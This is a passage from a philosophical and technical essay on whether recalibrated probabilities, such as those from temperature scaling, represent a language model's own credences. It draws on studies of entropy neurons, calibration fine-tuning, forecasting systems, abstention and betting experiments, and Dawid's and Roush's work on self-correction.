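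The location also matters in practice, because an analyst can use T = 2 only to read off the probability of "yes" and let the model write at T = 1, whereas halving the matrix flattens the probabilities for everything the model writes. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random number from a stated distribution and varied the temperature. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a valid number 99% of the time at T = 1 but only 18% at T = 2. To put the analyst's selective correction into the weights, a developer would have to make it depend on the context, which dividing a matrix by a constant cannot do.

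### What T = 1 means after reinforcement learning

Keeling and Street's defence of the training temperature depends on their description of training as next-token prediction. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities at any training temperature. If a developer divided the logits by 2 throughout training, an ideal network would learn logits twice as large and end up with the same probabilities. Using 1 as the training temperature is therefore a convention that doesn't affect the probabilities an ideal network gives at the temperature it was trained at.

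Reinforcement learning breaks this connection. At the optimum derived earlier, training adds r(y)/β to the log-probability of each answer, where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a calibrated probability of 0.81, a right answer earns 1 point, and training supplies no new information about the question. The probability of "yes" after training depends on the developer's choice of β:

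| β | Probability of "yes" at T = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 |

The evidence about the question is the same in every row. Developers usually sample at T = 1 during this kind of training, so T = 1 is still special, but only because the model's answers were rewarded at that setting. The probabilities at T = 1 combine an estimate with a preference for answers that score well.

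The developer's β is as external to the model's opinion as the user's T, but training writes the effect of β into the weights. A number can therefore come straight from the weights at the training temperature and still reflect the developer's arbitrary choice. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, the fact that 0.95 comes from the training temperature is little reason to prefer it to 0.813. That doesn't make 0.813 the better number, because a temperature of 2 undoes the effect of β only under the conditions on the reward set out earlier.

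### Neurons that act like a temperature

Networks can also rescale their own logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which appear in the last layer of several models. These neurons mainly make the whole distribution flatter or sharper, and do little to favour one token over another.

Entropy neurons scale the logits indirectly. Each layer of a network adds its output to a running vector, and just before the output matrix, a normalisation step divides this vector by a measure of its size. Some directions of the vector contribute almost nothing directly to the logits. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose vector has 768 dimensions, has about a dozen such directions, and its entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. This makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the rest of it, and the logits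 shrink too. If the addition is √3 times as long as the rest and at right angles to it, the total length doubles, because √(1 + 3) = 2. The logits then halve, apart from any fixed offsets, just as they do at T = 2.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed, first with the normalisation scale free to vary and then with it held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

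Repeated text provides the clearest example. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model was much more confident the second time, when it could copy, and one entropy neuron became more active. When they prevented this neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% in natural text with repeated phrases. The neuron had evidently been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, it slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

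The neuron responds to earlier parts of the network that detect repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the most important of these, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced that part's output with its average output during repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. This suggests that the neuron mostly responds to the fact that the text is repeating, rather than to the particular token being copied.

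Rescaling the logits can be part of how a model forms its confidence, since it would be strange to call the neuron an outside corrector and the sharper distribution the model's real prediction. But the network learned during training to vary the neuron's rescaling with the text, whereas the analyst applies one fixed amount fitted to an answer key.

The internal approach would gain support if post-training weakened such neurons, because the analyst's temperature would then replace something the pretrained network used to do. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this. They studied next-token prediction in models of up to 7 billion parameters and left question answering to future work. They also found neurons that regulate confidence differently, by moving predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. A temperature could not replace those neurons if post-training had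 weakened them.

### Training the correction into the weights

A developer can also train the network to produce better probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw random numbers from stated distributions. They call a model calibrated if its outputs follow the requested distribution, rather than if its confidence matches its accuracy. If the prompt specifies a 90% chance of a 1, the model should answer "1" in 90% of independent attempts.

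The training used 24 families of distributions, and the tests used 12 others. One version of the training gave the model the right probability for every possible next token, while the other showed it numbers drawn from the distribution. Both versions froze the original weights and put all the changes in a set of small added matrices. A developer can keep these matrices in a separate file or add them to the original weights without changing the output, so here too the boundary of the model depends partly on how the changes are stored.

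Both fine-tuned versions brought the models' samples closer to the requested distributions, typically reducing the error by a factor of two to four. To see whether adjusting the temperature could do as well, Baldelli and colleagues ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.246 at T = 1 and 0.209 at T = 3, compared with 0.097 and 0.116 for the fine-tuned versions. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model did worse than both fine-tuned versions in 10 of the 12 cases. Temperature doesn't change how the model ranks possible next tokens, so it can't make a number likely if the model wrongly ranks that number's tokens near the bottom.

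The training also had unintended effects. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 62% to 2% or 3%, although Qwen3-14B's did not fall. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made models less likely to work problems out. There is a good case that the new probabilities belong to the fine-tuned model, since it produces them at T = 1 without further adjustment. But when training has changed so much else, they are poor evidence of the original model's uncertainty.

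These experiments also bear on the urn test, where a model might estimate the chance correctly and still put nearly all its probability on the better answer. Both the original and the fine-tuned models could get the chances from Baldelli and colleagues' prompts, so the training probably changed how the models turned those chances into outputs, not their estimates of the chances.

Baldelli and colleagues did not measure whether the fine-tuned models are also less overconfident on questions of fact, and this would be useful to check next. If the models are, their original overconfidence probably came in part from the same tendency to favour the most likely answer, because the training used random numbers and no correct answers to factual questions.

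Alternatively, a developer could use reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. The model answers a question, states a confidence c, and receives a reward of −(c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model in the running example always states 95%, its average penalty is 0.174. Stating 81% would reduce this to 0.154. Like a correcting map, this training needs an answer key, but the network also receives the questions as input. Suppose the model is right on 95 of the first 100 questions and on 67 of the other 100. If its internal state distinguishes the two groups, it can learn to state 95% on the first and 67% on the second, which reduces the penalty to 0.134. A correcting map could not separate the groups if the raw probability is 0.95 on all 200 questions.

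If training makes the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on new questions, the network must be using information that a fixed correcting map never receives. The new confidence is therefore more plausibly the model's own than the map's output would be, though it may still differ from any credence the model had before training.

A proper scoring rule also does not guarantee that the trained model reports its credence. As Cooke notes, Bruno de Finetti introduced scoring rules in 1937 to encourage people to report honestly the probabilities they already hold. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts any weights that increase the reward, so it may change the model's opinion or only how the model reports it.

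Cooke also says that an analyst wants experts who "do not need to learn from the elicitation". If an expert widens his ranges after seeing that the true values keep falling outside them, his later answers depend on the earlier results, which violates the independence that Cooke's test assumes. A model trained with a scoring rule has learned from its results in the same way, so an analyst would need fresh questions to assess it.

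### The whole system as the forecaster

We could credit the system that contains both the model and its correction, instead of dividing the credit between them. Cooke's broad definition of an expert allows this. His test treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Results can support a hypothesis whether or not anyone believes it, so a system doesn't need credences to count as an expert in his sense.

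*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several language-model agents separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements in their reasoning, runs further searches and produces a combined estimate. Platt scaling then turns that estimate into the final probability.

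This correction moves probabilities away from 50%, the opposite direction from the running example. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.85, and they suggest RLHF as the likely cause. Kadavath and colleagues linked the same kind of training to overconfidence, and needed a temperature of 2.5 to flatten an assistant's token probabilities. Both could be right, since a model's token probabilities can be too extreme while the forecasts it states after doing research are too cautious. But knowing that RLHF distorts confidence is then little help in choosing the correction for a particular number.

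Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds by a fixed √3 (about 1.73) instead of the 2.27 that would have fitted best. This turns 0.85 into 0.95 but raises 0.6 only to 0.67, well short of the 0.85 in their example. They also found that a multiplier of 1.72 would have given the best scores for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. RLHF can't explain why the superforecasters were too cautious, but combining forecasts can produce the same caution in people and in language models. If several forecasters each have a different piece of evidence for an event, their average will be less confident than the forecast of someone who has all the evidence. When a correction makes up for this, the result may be better than any forecast they had in mind, so it can't be the recovered credence of a single forecaster.

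Alur and colleagues credit the AIA Forecaster as a whole with matching superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. This is fair, because the score depends on the final probability, which the searches and the supervisor help produce along with the scaling. But it is easy to count more things as part of a system. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. That combination is also a forecaster, and its parts include the market's traders, yet nobody would conclude that the traders or the language models had already held the combined probability.

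Identifying the system that made a forecast doesn't establish that the system has a credence. On Keeling and Street's account, the corrected probability could be the system's credence only if it helped explain what the system does. The AIA Forecaster scales its probability after the last search and the last round of reasoning, so the agents and the supervisor choose their searches without the corrected number. Only the people who use the forecast can act on it.

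## Which number the model acts on, and when it adopts a correction

According to Keeling and Street, a credence helps explain what its holder does. An analyst could therefore offer the model a choice that it would make differently with a credence of 0.95 than with one of 0.81.

Suppose the model in the running example gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it abstains. If its credence in an answer is p, the expected payoff of answering is

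p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so a model with a credence of 0.95 should answer and one with a credence of 0.81 should abstain. Answering all 200 questions would gain 162 points and lose 342. If the model answers them anyway, that suggests its credence is 0.95 and it is overconfident.

### Why one choice is not enough

The model's choices alone don't show which probability it acts on. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75, so a model that answers whenever its raw probability is above 0.9 also answers whenever its recalibrated probability is above 0.75. If a correct answer gains 1 point, a threshold of 0.9 is right when a mistake loses 9 points, and a threshold of 0.75 is right when it loses 3. A model with a raw probability of 0.95 might therefore have a credence of 0.95 and take the payoffs at face value, or it might have a credence of 0.81 and weigh losing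 9 points only three times as heavily as gaining 1. Any strictly increasing recalibration map allows the same two interpretations.

Varying the penalty for mistakes helps show which probability the model acts on. If a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score when the odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), are above λ. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a model that acts on its recalibrated probability should answer only when its raw odds are above λ².

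| Cost of a mistake | Credence needed to answer | Raw probability needed, if the model acts on it | Raw probability needed, if the model acts on the recalibrated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 |

A model that acts on its raw probabilities but gives every mistake twice the stated penalty would need twice the raw odds in each row. In the last column, the required odds instead rise faster than the penalty. But a model with the raw credences would produce that column exactly if it treated a loss of 3 as a loss of 9, a loss of 9 as a loss of 81, and so on.

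Bets have the same problem. In a small pilot with imaginary money, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that models were right about 99% of the time when they staked 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they staked little. The stakes clearly carry information about confidence, but turning a stake into a credence requires knowing how cautious the bettor is. Suppose a bettor stakes a share f of her wealth on an even-money bet. If an extra coin is worth 1/w to her when she has w coins, her best share is 2p − 1, which is 90% for a credence of 0.95 and 63% for a credence of 0.813. A more cautious bettor, for whom the extra coin is worth 1/w², should choose f so that

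p/(1 + f)² = (1 − p)/(1 − f)², or (1 + f)/(1 − f) = √(p/(1 − p))

The cautious bettor, with a credence of 0.95, also stakes 63% at even money, as the first bettor would with a credence of 0.813. Her caution has the same effect as a temperature of 2, which takes the square root of the odds implied by her credence. Even-money bets alone therefore can't distinguish her from the first bettor. Bets at other odds can, because at 3 to 1 she bets as the first bettor would with a credence of 0.72, whereas someone whose credence really was 0.813 would still bet on the basis of 0.813.

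*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a standard solution from economics to language models. Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities depend on how much the chooser values the outcomes but not on her other beliefs. With enough different lotteries, an analyst can work out those values and then infer her beliefs from her other choices.

A simpler version offers the same prize for either of two bets. The model can bet one way and win a point if its answer is right, or bet the other way and win a point if one of its 88 tickets wins a 100-ticket lottery. However much the model values the point, it should bet on its answer if its credence in that answer is 0.95 and on the tickets if its credence is 0.81. The correction doesn't change the lottery's chances, so the analyst can't restate this choice on the other scale. The test assumes that the model accepts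 the stated 88% as the tickets' chance of winning.

### The requirement that the model use the number

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The last means that the model must use the state when it produces its output. A probe that predicts whether statements are true may pick up information that the network never uses. A recalibrated probability that exists only in the analyst's spreadsheet fails this requirement, but an internal state corresponding to 0.81 could meet it.

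Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn this requirement into a test that needs no access to the network in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief the model acts on, then once we know that probability, the decision should give us no further information about whether the patient has the condition. The model should also move towards actions that are better for patients with the condition as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues found that the decisions did contain information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

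Because the test makes no assumption about how the model values outcomes, it can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.813. A strictly increasing map leaves both conditions unchanged, since each number can be worked out from the other and higher probabilities stay higher.

How much this matters depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states, and contrast this with the behaviourist view, common in economics, that they are numbers derived from an agent's choices. If two combinations of credences and values fit every possible choice equally well, a behaviourist has nothing left to discover, but on Keeling and Street's reading we can still ask which internal state produced the choices.

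### What models do when mistakes are costly

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the payoffs of the worked example and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when the penalty was 10 or more. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.91 at a penalty of 10, and above 0.99 at a penalty of 100. The model's decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

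Neither the stated nor the recalibrated number explains this behaviour. The stated confidence was far too high, so following a recalibrated number would have meant abstaining even more often. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence themselves, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 (on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty), but the model itself was not using the number. They acknowledge that a model's real confidence might differ from what it states. To justify answering at a penalty of 100, though, the model would need a credence of at least 0.99 in almost every answer to questions it usually gets wrong.

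Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a much closer connection between models' estimates and their decisions. They asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and to decide whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were approximately rational given its own estimates, so it attempted too many tasks, as a sincere but overconfident expert would. A recalibration map fitted to the models' successes would have given better estimates, but the uncorrected estimates explain what the models chose. Perhaps the results differ because a model is more inclined to answer an exam question than to attempt an optional task.

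The broadest test so far is in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case they collected 16 responses, including stated probabilities and decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at 2 to 1.

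They then tried to explain all the responses to a case with one hidden number, z. For the most capable models, the z inferred from some responses put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. For decisions with a threshold τ, they used the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β · (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Smolin and Wilder tie z to the probabilities the model states. If α is zero, the model is equally likely to act or not when z equals τ, so it uses its stated probability without adjustment. After fitting the formula to two of the three ways of describing a decision, they could accurately predict the third for the strongest models. The formula would fit less well if a model stated 0.95 but acted on 0.81, as it would with a temperature of 2 between statement and action. That model would switch at a stated 0.90 when τ was 0.75 and at 0.988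 when τ was 0.90, and a constant α can't account for a gap that grows with the threshold. These results therefore suggest that strong models act on something close to the number they state. A multiplier on the log-odds of τ would measure any remaining gap directly. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, so we can't infer a single scale from their decisions.

### Abstention and token probabilities

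The experiment that comes closest to directly comparing raw and recalibrated numbers uses token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, and fitted a temperature to another 1,000 questions. They then asked the original questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. In another version, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

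| Model | Fit to abstention, raw probability | Fit to abstention, recalibrated probability | Change in stated threshold that offsets one point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.063 | 0.153 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.043 | 0.191 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 1.49 |

The fit is a pseudo-R², which measures how well the confidence and some control variables together predict whether the model abstains. The recalibrated probability predicts abstention better for all four models, even though Kumaran and colleagues fitted the temperature to right and wrong answers, not abstentions. They suggest that the correction gives a better reading of the model's internal confidence. This result supports the internal approach.

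But part of the advantage probably comes from the shape of the scale. Kumaran and colleagues use the probability itself in their regression, and the raw probabilities crowd together near 1. If only two of the four options are plausible, GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 turns 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.9999 into 0.90. If the model abstains much more often on the first question than on the second, the regression can fit that difference much more easily with these values than with raw ones that differ by less than 0.01. They standardised both measures and still found the difference, but standardising only shifts and stretches a scale, so the values stay crowded. With log-odds as the predictor, the two measures would do equally well on two-option questions. The result shows that models treat 0.99 and 0.9999 as substantially different, which would be strange if these were credences and the stakes were ordinary,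 but it doesn't show that they treat 0.99 as 0.75. An analyst could test that by fitting a second temperature to the abstentions alone and checking whether it is near 4.1.

The instructed thresholds are more informative because they vary while the questions stay the same. A model that followed the instruction using its recalibrated probability would have a 1 in the last column and would be undecided whenever its confidence equalled the threshold. GPT-4o was undecided at a threshold of about 46% when its recalibrated probability was 80%, so it abstained far more than the instruction required. Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as nearly perfect, with an undecided point of about 76% for the same confidence, but that figure leaves out the effect of question difficulty in their fitted equation. Including it gives an undecided point of about 97% for a question of average difficulty, so DeepSeek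 answered when it should have abstained. None of the four models simply compares its recalibrated probability with the threshold.

### Changing the internal state

Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on Gemma 3 27B's activations. They averaged its internal states over 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and over 25 where it only slightly preferred answering, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on new questions reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%, compared with about 28% without intervention. So the model uses some internal state related to confidence, as Herrmann and Levinstein require.

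They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This division is less persuasive than the intervention itself. The probability of the abstain option is nearly the same thing as the decision to abstain, so we would expect it to account for most of the effect. The vector also has no units, and adding it makes the model more likely to answer regardless of whether the state it changes represents 0.95 or 0.81.

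There may be more than one such state. A linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the recalibrated probability and 39% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated. Most of what the probe captured about each was independent of the other, and both the probability and the stated confidence helped predict abstention. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before being told that they could withdraw an answer. The ratings were better at predicting which answers the models would withdraw than which were wrong, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the models that answered without written reasoning, the part of the rating that token probabilities couldn't explain predicted withdrawal (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

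Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is right. However, mistaken beliefs would produce a similar result. A person who is confident for bad reasons still acts on her confidence, so it predicts what she does better than whether she is right. Kumaran also points out that recalibrating the ratings with an increasing map wouldn't change AUROC. His results therefore bear on which kind of confidence guides the model, but not on whether the model acts on a stated 95% as 0.95 or as 0.81.

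It is also hard to tell from a model's changes of mind which probability it acts on. Suppose an independent adviser who is right 85% of the time disagrees with the model on a yes/no question. The advice should shift the model's log-odds by 1.73, which is enough to change its mind if its credence is 0.813 (log-odds of 1.47) but not if its credence is 0.95 (2.94). But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) models these changes as the result of initial confidence and an excessive weight on contrary advice. If the model gives contrary advice double weight, it will change its mind even at 0.95.

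### Learning one's own record

The evidence so far suggests that strong models, at least, act on the number they state, but it is unclear whether models act on their token probabilities. A model might still come to act on a corrected number if it learned how often its past answers were right. If a human expert learns that only 81% of the answers he was 95% confident in were right, and becomes 81% confident as a result, the new number is clearly his own.

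A theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid seems to leave a rational forecaster no reason to do this. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers someone who gives a probability pᵢ for each event in a sequence after learning how all the earlier ones turned out. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Now pick out some of the events by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as "every event he gave 0.95". If he is coherent, he must be certain that the average of Yᵢ − pᵢ over these events will approach zero as their number grows without limit. By his own lights, each difference has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so the differences are uncorrelated. The variance of their average over n events is then at most 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero. (Dawid's proof needs a stronger argument to get from this to certainty.)

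A coherent forecaster must therefore give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, though real forecasters often are. Dawid calls the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". If a forecaster is sure that each of 200 answers independently has a 95% chance of being right, he expects about 190 right answers, give or take 3. Getting only 162 right would astonish him, but it would give him no reason to change his next forecast.

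That stubbornness comes from his certainty about his own accuracy, not from coherence. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 7/8 chance that he is right on 97% of such questions and a 1/8 chance that he is right on only 81%. His credence in an answer is then

7/8 × 0.97 + 1/8 × 0.81 = 0.95

If two of his first ten answers are wrong, Bayes' theorem raises the chance of the lower accuracy to 58%, and his credence in the next answer falls to 0.88. After all 200 results it is 0.81. He has been coherent throughout and never applied a global map, so Kadane and Fischhoff's theorem does not rule this out. He also ends up at the analyst's number, but his credence really was 0.95 at the start and changed because of the record.

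Dawid's theorem also requires feedback. A language model that answers 200 questions in separate conversations learns none of the results, so even perfect coherence would not make it certain that it is calibrated.

### Roush on second-guessing oneself

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues in *Second Guessing* (2009) that people should correct themselves in this way. Bayesians usually assume what she calls self-respect: given that my credence in a claim q is x, my probability for q should be x. Roush thinks this holds only in the absence of information about how reliable I am. If I have such information, her rule is

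P(q | my credence in q is x, and the objective probability of q when my credence is x is y) = y

She defends it with the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that our credence in a claim should match its objective chance if we know that chance. The analyst's correcting map is an estimate of y for every x. On Roush's account, then, a person who knows her own calibration curve should read off the corrected value and adopt it. (If a client is already correcting her for the same fault, as in Savage's scenario, she should tell him first.)

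She shouldn't apply the same curve twice, though. With a temperature of 2, the first correction would take her from 0.95 to 0.813 and the second to 0.68, but the record covers how often she was right before she began correcting herself. To revise again, she would need a record of her new credences, and if those are calibrated, she doesn't need to revise them.

The main objection comes from work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has handled her other evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen imagines a person who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. Suppose the drug didn't affect her and her reasoning was sound. The premises still entail her answer, whatever she learns about the drug. Some philosophers conclude that she should stay confident,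 because lowering her confidence would mean disregarding conclusive evidence. Christensen thinks she should lower it, but he accepts that this involves setting aside some of her evidence, which is a real drawback.

The objection is strongest against a correction that treats very different questions alike. If a model gives 0.95 both to the claim that 17 is prime and to a half-remembered date, a record of 81% accuracy is a poor reason to doubt that 17 is prime. Roush can reply that y must be the probability for this particular claim, which a frequency over a mixed set of questions may estimate badly. That reply doesn't answer the logic puzzle, where the person cannot tell from her own perspective that her reasoning was sound. On either view, though, the lower number is hers once she adopts it, and the dispute is about whether she should.

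### Models that see their record

People remember some of their successes and failures, but current language models generally have no built-in record of theirs. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) points out this lack, which means someone has to supply the record through training or in the prompt. The paper also reports that models have little or no special insight into their own correctness, and that a predictor trained on the histories of several models can predict whether their answers are correct more accurately than their own logits can. So a model may learn nothing from its record that an outside observer couldn't. The resulting credence could still be the model's own, since people also learn about themselves from evidence available to others.

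Barkan and colleagues let models experience failures within a single conversation. Some became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others didn't improve. For the models that improved, the correction affected their decisions as well as their stated confidence, which is strong evidence that they had adopted it.

*REHEARSE* (2025) puts a series of earlier confidence statements and their scores in the prompt, without changing the weights. This lowered the ECE by up to 0.727 and raised the AUROC by up to 0.133. No strictly increasing map could have raised the AUROC, so the models must have changed how they ranked answers by confidence, as well as their overall confidence. The method also has the model reason step by step, which may account for some of the gain. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models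 remember where a piece of information came from, found that simple right-or-wrong feedback changed their confidence but did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This looks more like the effect of the analyst's map, although the feedback may not have moved confidence to the right level.

None of these results shows a model arriving at the analyst's number. To test for that, an analyst could fit a map to 200 answers, show the model the same 200 results, and compare the model's probabilities with the map's on new questions. A low ECE would not show that they match. Like the model trained with a scoring rule, this one might learn to say 95% on some questions and 67% on others, and be right that often in each group. It would be perfectly calibrated without ever saying 81%, the number the map would give for every answer.

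A model could also state 81% without adopting it. If the prompt mentions that 81% of its earlier answers were right, the model can copy the figure and still answer every question when a mistake loses 9 points. The analyst would have to repeat the payoff test after showing the model its record, with the same precautions about risk.

Even a model that passed would hold the new credence only while the record remained in its context. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model from an instance of it, which is the model together with a particular text it has read or written. They found that an instance's beliefs can change meaningfully as it reasons. The 0.81 would belong to the instance that had read the record, and the same weights would give 0.95 again in a new conversation.
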